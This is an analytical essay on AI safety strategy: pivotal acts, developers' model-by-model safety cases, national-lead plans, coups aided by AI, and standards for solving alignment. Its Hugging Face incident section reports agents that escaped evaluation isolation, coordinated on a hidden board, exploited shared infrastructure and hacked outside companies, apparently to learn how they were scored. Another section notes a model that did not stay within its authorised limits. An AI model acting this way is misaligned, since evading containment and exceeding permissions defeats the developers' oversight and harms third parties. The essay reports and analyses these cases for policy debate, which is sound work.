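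### What the procedure does not ask

The people who planned a pivotal act wanted to know whether one AI could safely end the danger for good. Yudkowsky's harmless sponge would fail that test because it can't end the danger, but it would pass the one developers use now. An AI able to melt the world's GPUs would cross almost any capability threshold a developer has written down.

The two standards also weigh risk against different things. Yudkowsky would have launched an AI with nearly even odds of killing a billion people because he thought the alternative was almost certain extinction. A company releasing a better coding assistant has no comparable benefit to justify such a risk, so it has to show that the risk is small. Its argument covers only that release. The next model needs its own argument, as does every rival's model, and the developers' policies describe no point at which people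 can stop making them.

### The dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company to not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that unconditional pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

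The difference is largest at the threshold for automated research, where AI could greatly speed up its own development. Anthropic thinks every developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that even a malicious employee with full access could not get significant help from its AI in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, systematic alignment assessments, and published reports that outsiders review.

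Anthropic justifies the change with the familiar argument that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will wait until it matches their standard. Neither promise covers the case in which a close rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has not promised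 to. The measured leads between developers have been short, so this may well be the usual case.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Both can be right. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic would do under pressure, but a pledge that Anthropic can drop in such conditions gives rivals less reason to think it would stop if they did.

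### A grade that moves with the models

Anthropic publishes a verdict on the risk from misalignment with each important model. In February 2026 it judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe to be "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published in June, rates the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. The July verdict on Claude Opus 5, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, was "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview". The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk as "low". If Anthropic uses these words consistently, the risk rose from "very low" to "low" in seven months while every model passed.

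Anthropic often judges a model by comparing it with another model. In May, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the risks of releasing Opus 4.8 remained low, partly because it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relies on a similar comparison with Claude Fable 5. This is sensible when the stronger model is already in use, because a weaker one adds little danger. But a mistake about the stronger model carries over to every model that Anthropic compares with it.

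*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* finds this pattern in several places, where a reassuring conclusion relies on a comparison or test that Anthropic's other findings put in doubt. It concludes that some verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The paper also shows an advantage of this approach over a secret plan to melt GPUs, because Anthropic published its reasons and readers could identify the weak ones.

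### A threshold that Anthropic crossed in advance

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told the American securities regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company based this judgment on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold.

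Both statements can be true, because there are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.2 is not close to doing. The second is for Anthropic to observe *or expect* AI progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. For this second route, progress must also seem likely to keep accelerating. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms would normally make training nine times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

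In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which read the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures and thought the public version understated the speed-up. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. According to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), METR has since estimated that AI could account for about 80 per cent of this year's acceleration.

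Counting expected models is wise because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and Anthropic admits it has previously recognised an acceleration only in hindsight. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts to avoid helping competitors, and it did not say which future models it meant or when it expected them.

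Anthropic had also redefined the threshold in July to exclude AI that only kept progress steady while other sources of progress slowed. This made the threshold harder to cross, which should reduce the suspicion that companies invite when they rewrite their own thresholds. Four months later, Anthropic still declared that it had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic did less than a reader of the 2025 policy would have expected. It said it was evaluating the implications and put off pre-training its next model, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents such voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, condemned the company's pursuit of AI that can build itself. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic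 har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about uncontrollable systems while telling potential investors that self-improvement is their competitive advantage.

### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking evaluation in July 2026 tests whether judging models one at a time can catch a failure involving many agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack came mainly from a research model used only internally, and the models involved were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and broke into other companies' systems.

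METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a hidden board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

A test of one agent at a time could easily miss this. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out during a run. In a hundred separate trials, there is a 90 per cent chance that no agent finds one. With 1,200 agents, there is a 70 per cent chance that at least one does, and if they can exchange messages, it can tell all the others. The agents can also divide up a job too large for any one of them.

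The definition of a safety case can cover this, since "a given context" can include a thousand copies on shared machines. But whoever writes the case would have to think of it and run tests at that scale. The incident also happened during a test of dangerous abilities, before there was any release to decide on. A company that applies its strictest standard at release has already run the model many times by then, possibly with some safeguards removed to see what it can do.

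The number of agents is only part of the explanation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, and that the company called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. A good assessment of the individual model might have stopped the work in June. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, the other outside investigator, to look only at 7 to 13 July. They therefore cannot settle how much such an assessment would have helped.

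### Moving the decision earlier

OpenAI responded by applying its standard earlier in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger safeguards throughout training, citing the incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before wider use inside the company.

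In late September it called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Amodei's proposed law would likewise make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. A safety case written before training comes early enough to prevent harm during testing, but it has less evidence behind it than a later one, because it has to rely on smaller models and on guesses about how far their behaviour will carry over.

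Sometimes a developer learns how a model fails only by using it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and then restored limited access. This case shows a per-model standard at its best, because a project with one decisive AI would have had no second attempt. Correcting a model after it fails works only as long as the failures are small enough to survive.

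The standard can also stop a release. In September OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters. By 17 November the company had launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, Techkoll reported. Seven weeks may have been enough to fix the fault, but outsiders can judge that only if OpenAI publishes its argument for the release as well as its decision.

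### When everyone passes and the danger still grows

A developer can defend a release by pointing out that similar models are already available. Suppose five companies each sell a model that gives a would-be poisoner the same help. Each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, although the five together have made the poisoner's task much easier. Anthropic's rules allow this argument, which the company calls a marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and a separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve, and Anthropic's report must explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

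OpenAI has a similar exception. According to AiNews, it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises rigorous checks first. If several companies have such clauses, one such release can loosen the standard for all of them.

Amodei wants regulators to block any model that passes a given level of capability without a matching improvement in safety, though he does not specify the levels. Critics quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) say this would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's law would let capability rise as long as the safety arguments seemed to keep up.

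No procedure can settle whether they can keep up, because that is a question about alignment. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he thinks careful choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In thezvi's view, good safeguards do solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that is weak evidence about systems that can outthink the people who write the safety cases.

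Amodei also relies on Anthropic's example to raise standards at other companies, because they copy practices that attract staff and customers. He acknowledges that this works better for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

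## Plans that still rely on one winner

Amodei wants to stay in the lead partly to set an example and partly because he thinks democracies must be well ahead of autocracies when powerful AI arrives. This second reason fits badly with the usual story that people who worry about AI gave up on a single winner. The old plan combined a term ("pivotal act"), an aim (ending the acute risk period) and a means (one actor so far ahead that nobody could resist it), and people have since dropped some of these and kept others.

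### Is a ban a pivotal act?

MIRI still aims for a pivotal act but has dropped its earlier means of achieving one. Oliver Habryka, defending the term in the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, wrote that MIRI was working towards an international ban on AI as its pivotal act, possibly followed by a programme to raise human intelligence. "I am working on pivotal acts all day!" he added, and complained that people often take the term to mean taking over the world.

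A treaty could count as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition, which concerns only an action's long-run effect, not who carries it out or whether they use an AI. Most of Arbital's examples are jobs for a task AGI, but it lists enhancing human intelligence separately.

The difficulty is how long a ban would last. A permanent ban would keep out good superintelligences along with bad ones, and one that collapsed after fifteen years would only delay them. Steven Byrnes, in the same discussion as Habryka, understood Yudkowsky's current view to be that people could hope for an extra decade or two at most, after which they would need a different plan.

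Arbital's list includes preventing all hostile superintelligences, with a note that in the nice case this would be only temporary. A temporary ban can therefore qualify if people end it because they are ready, but not if it breaks down before then. In Habryka's version, smarter people would make humanity ready, and the ban would give them time to grow up and do the work. His version fits the definition if he means both measures together, but much less well if he means the ban alone, since even a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology is only a borderline case on the list.

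### A two-year lead for the free world

Leopold Aschenbrenner kept the means and the aim but described them in Cold War terms. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024, after he raised concerns about its security, according to a course page from Aalborg University. That year he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on the race to superintelligence, and he has since founded an investment fund of the same name.

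In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

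Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Each year of lead would equal at least ten years of ordinary progress, so a lead of two or three years would reproduce the military gap of the 1991 Gulf War. Epoch AI finds that American models have led Chinese ones by seven months on average, which would equal about six years of progress at a rate of ten years per calendar year. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be enough if AIs improve themselves very quickly. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines and huge numbers of tiny drones could sabotage its missiles.

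The comparison is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards. The 1991 coalition had to drive an army out of Kuwait, and its technology was superb for that. In 2003 the United States had a similar advantage over Iraq, won quickly again, and then struggled for years to control the country. Aschenbrenner's evidence is about battles, but stopping every government from building superintelligence would require long-term inspection and enforcement.

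He considers a treaty between equals fanciful. He argues that a government that takes AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. He contrasts this with the arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built a few hundred more gained little. An agreement to have none would be much less stable, because the first country to cheat would gain an enormous advantage. He thinks limits on superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. But his argument assumes that the country that cheats survives. If both governments believed that a hurried superintelligence would probably kill them too, neither would expect to gain by cheating.

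His own plan begins with a lead of about two years. The leading democracies use up part of it when safety requires, for instance to stop for six months while AIs are rapidly improving one another. A lead of two months would be too short for such a pause. Once it is clear that they will win, they offer China and other adversaries a deal. The democracies share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in those countries' affairs, and in return those countries accept safety rules and give up building superintelligence of their own. He models the deal on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which in his view ultimately rested on American military power.

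MIRI's 2017 plan and Aschenbrenner's have much the same steps: a lead, time to make the AI safe, a decisive capability, and then an end to everyone else's dangerous projects. Aschenbrenner gives the job to a group of states instead of a company, and he hopes other states will sign an agreement before anyone has to use force.

### A coalition of democracies

In October 2024, Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that democracies form an "entente". According to *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the coalition would work closely with private AI companies to gain a clear advantage by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying autocracies chips and chipmaking machines. It would also offer other countries the benefits of AI if they did not compete. If all went well, Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the dominance they had when the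 Soviet Union collapsed.

Anthropic has since adopted the goal of a lead as company policy. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it wrote that the need for democracies to keep the lead should be a central theme of the next summit. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) says it may be possible to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if the American government stops chip smuggling, closes off Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, and prevents them from copying American models through mass use of fake accounts. New American models of 2028 would then have no Chinese equal until 2029 or 2030.

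Anthropic's case rests mainly on chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. That is good evidence of a large gap in hardware, but the gap in models has been only months on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic says the gap in models is smaller because of smuggling and copying. Part of the reason may be that Chinese researchers get more out of less computing power, which better enforcement would not stop. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these policies, since they would hold back its competitors.

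A longer lead would let American companies follow Amodei's proposals for a slower pace for more time before Chinese companies caught up. Suppose American companies take nine months over each generation instead of six, which is roughly the longest delay a 90-day wait would cause, while Chinese companies keep advancing at the old speed. The American lead would then shrink by four months a year. A seven-month lead would last 21 months, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would last three to six years. If the Chinese companies depend on copying American models as heavily as Anthropic claims, they would slow down too and the lead would last longer.

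Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest with no stated end. The lead Aschenbrenner describes is supposed to end in a settlement that stops others from building superintelligence, while the lead Anthropic describes has to be renewed with every generation of models, so the risk of losing it never goes away. Anthropic's plan keeps most of the old reliance on a dominant actor but does not clearly explain how that actor would end the acute risk period.

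Amodei comes closer to a plan that relies on one winner. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, argues that a coalition of democracies with "predominance" in powerful AI could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit what they do to their own people. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. Aschenbrenner would promise China that nobody will interfere. A Chinese government that expected democracies to follow Amodei's plan would have little reason to believe that promise, particularly since a power with a decisive lead could break it later with almost no consequences.

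### What Washington wants

American governments have adopted the goal of winning the AI race more readily than the fear behind it, that AI could escape human control. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly out of a belief that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's global dominance in AI. *Beyond human control* (2025) quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, as saying that a world in which China could outcompete America in AI "should be unacceptable to any American". It also describes the administration as sceptical that AI could escape control.

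Dominance here mostly means selling more, setting standards and having the stronger army. A government can want all that without planning to stop others from building a superintelligence, and neither the order nor Sacks's remark commits the United States to stopping them. Some military writers go further. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University, calls on the "Free World" to win the AGI race and also to avert the existential risks the winner would still face. That is one author's view, and American policy has adopted only the goal of winning the race.

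Relying on one dominant actor is now most common among people who seldom talk about pivotal acts, while the aim of ending the danger for good is strongest among people who want no single actor to dominate. Aschenbrenner is unusual in keeping both ideas.

### An AI that obeys a government

The national plans need a much more powerful AI than Yudkowsky's task AGI, which he wanted to stay far below real superintelligence and do as little as possible. Aschenbrenner imagines a billion superintelligent scientists, with robots to build what they design, and their output has to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state. A coalition that held its AIs at a safer, lower level would risk losing the advantage that the plan depends on. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei compares a country without such AI, facing one that has it, to mice at war with humans.

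The AI would take its goals from a government, so it would not need to work out what humanity wants. This narrows the values it has to get right, but by less than it seems, because people in a government may disagree and the AI has to know whose orders count. Suppose an unlawful order must pass through ten officers, each with a one-in-five chance of refusing. It will get through about one time in nine. An army of AIs that obeys whoever gives the orders will carry it out every time. To restore the protection the officers provided, the AIs would have to recognise and refuse unlawful orders, even from a president, and still never refuse a lawful one because they thought they knew better.

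Aschenbrenner warns that a dictator with robotic soldiers and police "programmed to be perfectly obedient" would no longer need to fear a coup or a popular revolt. But a democracy that won the race would have access to the same kind of soldiers.

### Capture from within

A crash programme to beat China would make it easier to carry out the AI-enabled coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar described in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought. It would help plotters whether they relied on AIs loyal to one leader, on secret loyalties or on sole access to the strongest systems. A few officials would direct the programme, only people with security clearance could inspect the models, and everyone else would have to use weaker ones. Aschenbrenner wants the laboratories locked down to keep China from stealing their work, but that secrecy would also keep out people who might notice a hidden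 loyalty.

A regime installed by an ordinary coup can fail later, when the plotters fall out or the dictator dies. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains why a regime with loyal AGI might not have that weakness. It could store its goals in digital minds and use error correction, the technique that keeps computer files intact, to preserve them almost perfectly for millions of years. AIs could fill every post the regime needs, so it would not depend on a new generation of people sharing its beliefs.

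Those AIs might still change their values as they learned new things. To guard against this, the regime could start a fresh copy of the original system whenever a hard question arose, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. It could also reset its workers often and take majority votes among copies with slightly different experiences. At the extreme, it could forbid any line of philosophy that seemed likely to change minds.

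The institution would also have to keep out challengers. With uncontested economic and military dominance, it could cheaply run enough surveillance to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They assume that alignment has been solved and that AIs are only about as capable as people. They argue that such a regime is feasible, not that anyone will build one.

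The national plans aim to create uncontested dominance. An institution could use the methods of lock-in to guarantee that people always make their decisions democratically, so lock-in need not mean tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues think that some kinds of stability may be crucial if liberal democracy is to survive. Aschenbrenner would welcome that, since he says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are and trusts competition and the correction of mistakes. But the coalition would have to refrain from using its power to decide which values are right, and he admits that the temptation would be terrible.

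Current Affairs objects that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and that he is handing this power to the American military under a president the magazine calls an imperialist. Amodei accepts part of this. He ranks democracies second among the threats, after the Chinese Communist Party, and also lists AI companies like his own. He fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He wants laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment, against mass surveillance and propaganda at home, and oversight of military AI by branches of government other than the executive. These safeguards are sensible, but the government they restrain would have to adopt them while its officials believed that any delay helped China.

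### "Otherwise China wins"

Supporters of a national lead reply that giving it up would let someone worse dominate the world. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes an interview in which Aschenbrenner said that the race would decide "whether liberal democracy survives". Amodei considers an alternative, a balance of power in which several countries have strong AI and none can conquer the others. He thinks it could easily collapse, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a small lead may grow. Even if it held, each autocracy could use its AI to crush its own people, and nobody outside could help them.

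That is a strong reason not to let an autocracy dominate, but a weaker reason for democracies to seek dominance, because a faction inside the winning coalition might seize control. Suppose an autocratic rival has a 20 per cent chance of permanent dominance if democracies only try to keep up, and a 5 per cent chance if they go all out to win, with the democracies winning the other 95 per cent of the time. Going all out then lowers the chance of a lasting tyranny only if the chance of such a seizure after they win is less than about 16 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the risk that an AI built in a hurry escapes everyone's control, which would count further against racing.

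The figure of 20 per cent also depends on what democracies do. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his account of an unavoidable contest for national survival helps bring that contest about. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who thought humanity failed to remove the twentieth century's existential threats because governments kept treating them as matters of national defence rather than dangers to everyone. Critch had made a similar point about laboratories that plan a pivotal act. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls Amodei's strategy fundamentally flawed even by the standard of American national security, and reports that some people in Washington circles privately call it "crush China".

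Aschenbrenner would answer that Beijing will race anyway once it understands what AGI is worth, and that American restraint would only slow America down. He may be right about Beijing. But as the deterrence theorists point out, a government that expects to lose permanently has the most reason to sabotage the leader before it wins, and Aschenbrenner expects large incentives for a first strike. His deal is meant to come before any such attack. The Americans would have to be far enough ahead for China to know it had lost, and China would have to accept this while it could still attack their data centres.

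## Whether the bar fell

The usual account is that alignment became easier when researchers gave up on a single decisive AI, because a system that nobody has to trust with the world does not need to be as trustworthy. Readers can test this account against the table, which lists what seven plans require of AI on each dimension of the success bar.

| Plan | Capability | Breadth of values | Reliability | Number of systems | Duration |
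|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly sovereign | Beyond anything that could oppose it | Nearly all of human value, or a sound way of finding it | Must work on its first real use, since nobody outside can correct it | One | Forever, or until it replaces itself |
| Pivotal act | Enough to overcome everyone else's resistance to one task | Enough to do the task without a disaster | Nearly even odds of mass death are acceptable, on the first critical try | One | One task, though guarding the result could take decades |
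| AI researchers | A good scientist's at first, far more later | Honest work and no hidden aims | Ordinary errors are tolerable, but each verdict that a successor is safe must be right | Every agent in the series | Through the handover and after it |
| Shared defence | Enough to find weaknesses before attackers do | Little more than following instructions safely | Some failures are tolerable if the defences contain them | Every AI too strong for the defences | As long as anyone can build such an AI |
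| Halt | No more than today's | No more than today's | The burden falls on inspectors | None, but nobody may build a dangerous one | As long as the halt lasts |
| Model-by-model judgement | Whatever the newest model has | Enough to avoid catastrophe in the permitted uses | Low risk of catastrophe each time; developers can repair smaller failures | Every powerful model from every developer | No stated end |
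| Decisive national lead | Enough to overwhelm a nuclear-armed state | Enough to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones | High, because the AI runs armies | Every system the coalition relies on | Until rivals settle, then as long as someone must enforce the deal |

Some entries are debatable, especially for plans whose advocates have never said how reliable their AI must be. Deterrence has no row because it has the same requirement as a halt, that nobody builds dangerous AI.

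The bar fell furthest on how much of human values an AI must get right. A friendly sovereign had to get nearly everything people care about right, and no other plan requires that at the start. But this change came when MIRI turned to task AGI in the mid-2010s, while it still wanted a decisive act. Researchers who later gave up the decisive act lowered this requirement little further, because a task AGI already needed only enough understanding to do its job without causing a disaster.

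The bar for capability fell at the later step, because an AI that works like a good scientist or searches software for flaws doesn't have to overcome everyone else's resistance. The fall is temporary if development continues. Yudkowsky wanted the task AGI to stay far below superintelligence, but a series of automated researchers is supposed to lead to it.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* gives a reason to think that people can keep AI aligned as it becomes more capable. Developers needed alignment methods that carried over from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, not all the way from GPT-3, and next they will need methods that carry over to GPT-5.4's successor. A critic in the discussion replied that this relies on the AI making no drastic move after each small increase in intelligence before people have updated their defences. Small steps make each transfer easier, but they don't help much if one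 of them makes the AI able to succeed at such a move.

Reliability is the hardest dimension to compare. The pivotal act has the least strict reliability figure in the table, but it was demanding because it had to succeed on the first critical try. That requirement still applies without a pivotal act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that people have to get alignment right on that try, and disputes only the idea that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures beforehand. If nobody stops the other developers, each will have its own first critical try.

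This is why every plan that lets development continue now requires more AI systems to be safe, and for longer. The pivotal act needed one safe AI, while the plan to use AIs as researchers needs a safe AI at every stage. If each model is judged separately, every company needs a safe AI at every stage, with no end date.

### Wei Dai's success stories

In September 2019, Wei Dai's *AI Safety "Success Stories"* compared five ways AI safety research might lead to a good outcome. *AI Success Models*, a catalogue of posts on the subject, lists it along with later comparisons such as Steven Byrnes's *Four visions of Transformative AI success* (2024).

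Two of Dai's stories are the friendly sovereign and the pivotal act under other names. In a third, the "corrigible contender", each AI serves the short-term preferences of some person or group and competes for resources and influence with other AIs, including any unaligned ones. In the "interim quality-of-life improver", the world's powers together hold back dangerous AI while people use limited AIs to cure diseases and solve other pressing problems. In the "research assistant", a project that is slightly ahead builds AIs to help it get further ahead.

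Dai rated the difficulty of the safety problems in each story as "very high" for the sovereign, "high" for the corrigible contender, "medium" for the pivotal act and "low" for the other two. The contender is roughly what remains if nobody carries out a decisive act and governments reach no agreement. He probably rated it harder than the pivotal act because the makers of a sovereign or a pivotal AI start far ahead and can sacrifice some capability for safety, while a contender has no lead and must be at least as capable as its unaligned rivals.

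The two low ratings come with conditions. The quality-of-life improver is the only one of the five that assumes strong global coordination, and the research assistant is a stage on the way to one of the more definitive stories. Rohin Shah, whom Dai credited with the idea of the quality-of-life improver, answered that the world might not need much coordination if safe AIs turned out to be as capable as unsafe ones, but would need a great deal if anyone could easily build a powerful unaligned AI.

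Dai called his ratings subjective and invited disagreement. One reader questioned his view that the pivotal act relies heavily on its human operators, arguing that they would be highly competent and careful, and that the act would remove most later chances of human error. Another commenter replied that this made the operators unlikely to fail, but that just as much would still depend on them. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone asked what the operators would do after shutting down their rivals, when they held an extremely powerful AI that takes orders and many governments wanted to obtain it. By Dai's ratings, the move from a sovereign to a pivotal act had already shifted much of the burden from the AI to people.

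### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starts from two goals. One is safety, which he defines as avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power in ways nobody intended become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.

In Carlsmith's terms, people *solve* the alignment problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main abilities on people's behalf. They *handle* it if they stay safe and build such agents but can safely use them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or in very tight confinement. They *avoid* it if they never build them. Only a loss of control counts as failure, so Carlsmith calls staying safe by giving up the benefits a "costly non-failure".

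By these definitions, a halt avoids the problem. So does a pivotal act, at least at first, because its AI would stay well below superintelligence. The plan for AI researchers aims to solve the problem. Model-by-model judgement leaves all three open, since a developer who finds an agent too dangerous for general use can restrict or shelve it.

Carlsmith also describes five stricter standards, none of which he requires:

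- *Safety at all scales.* People are in a position to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build.
- *Fully competitive safety.* They can do that while keeping pace with rivals who take no precautions.
- *Permanent safety.* The world is secure from a loss of control forever.
- *Near-term safety.* No loss of control happens for some shorter time, for instance the first few decades after the first superintelligence.
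- *Complete alignment.* The AI fully shares the values that people would endorse after ideal reflection, which is what CEV was for.

Carlsmith's standard is therefore far below the friendly sovereign's in breadth and duration. It also doesn't require ending the acute risk period, which was MIRI's aim for the pivotal act. Carlsmith allows that someone could solve the problem in his sense too late to prevent a disaster. A rogue AI might already be loose, the successful developer might have little power compared with reckless ones, or its methods might be too slow for an ongoing race. He leaves stabilising the world out of his definition to keep to the technical question, and because some ways of doing it, such as extensive top-down control, are frightening in themselves.

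He also doesn't count it as a loss of control when people hand power to AIs voluntarily, though he says the result can still be bad. Critch's Production Web, in which companies automate themselves until nobody can stop them, might therefore not count as an alignment failure. The bar appears to have fallen partly because such dangers have been reclassified as political or economic problems, which somebody still has to deal with.

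Carlsmith's reason for not requiring complete alignment does not depend on how many AIs there are. The classic argument for requiring it is that people cannot confine or correct a superintelligence with long-term goals, that it will pursue those goals to an extreme, and that any error in them will ruin the future. Carlsmith doesn't take any of these steps for granted. He thinks people can probably limit what a superintelligence can do, give it firm rules such as not lying, and keep the ability to shut it down. If he is right, even a project with a decisive lead would not need complete alignment. Otherwise, every superintelligence that could escape control would need it, even in a world with many of them.

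### Safe AI has to keep up

If nobody stops the other developers, safe AI has to survive among unsafe AI. In 2017 Christiano wrote that this requires methods that are secure, meaning that they work even under the worst conditions, scalable, meaning that they keep working as AI becomes more powerful, and competitive. He wrote that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, because you can build a spreadsheet instead, and that the difficulty is to build safe AIs about as capable and efficient as the best that anyone could build by any means. He would count a method as a success if the share of resources it used fell towards zero as AIs became more powerful.

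He reasoned that if safety measures make AI systems much less efficient, the most efficient systems will by default belong to whoever accepts the greatest risk. Laws can force everyone to accept the lost efficiency, but a country that holds back its own industry may fall behind one that doesn't. The greater the loss, the harder it is to get everyone to agree to it.

Suppose careful companies' AIs do 90 per cent of all AI work. If the amount they do grows by 20 per cent a year, while the amount careless companies' AIs do grows by 50 per cent, the careless companies' AIs will do more than half of the work within ten years. The careful companies' AIs may never have harmed anyone, but they will no longer have much influence over what happens.

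The pivotal act plan assumed a project so far ahead that it could succeed with an inefficient AI, and once the act had stopped the other projects, nobody would be left to outcompete it. The retreat from this plan clearly raised the standard for efficiency, because a safe AI that works at half the speed of an unsafe one could have performed a pivotal act but could lose a long economic contest.

Christiano's standard may be higher than survival requires. One critic thought it might be impossible to show that an AI will never fail catastrophically, even if the AIs people build never do. Researchers could then spend years pursuing a guarantee they did not need. Christiano thought that if nobody can meet his standard, researchers should first understand why, so they can better prepare for a future without a fully satisfying solution.

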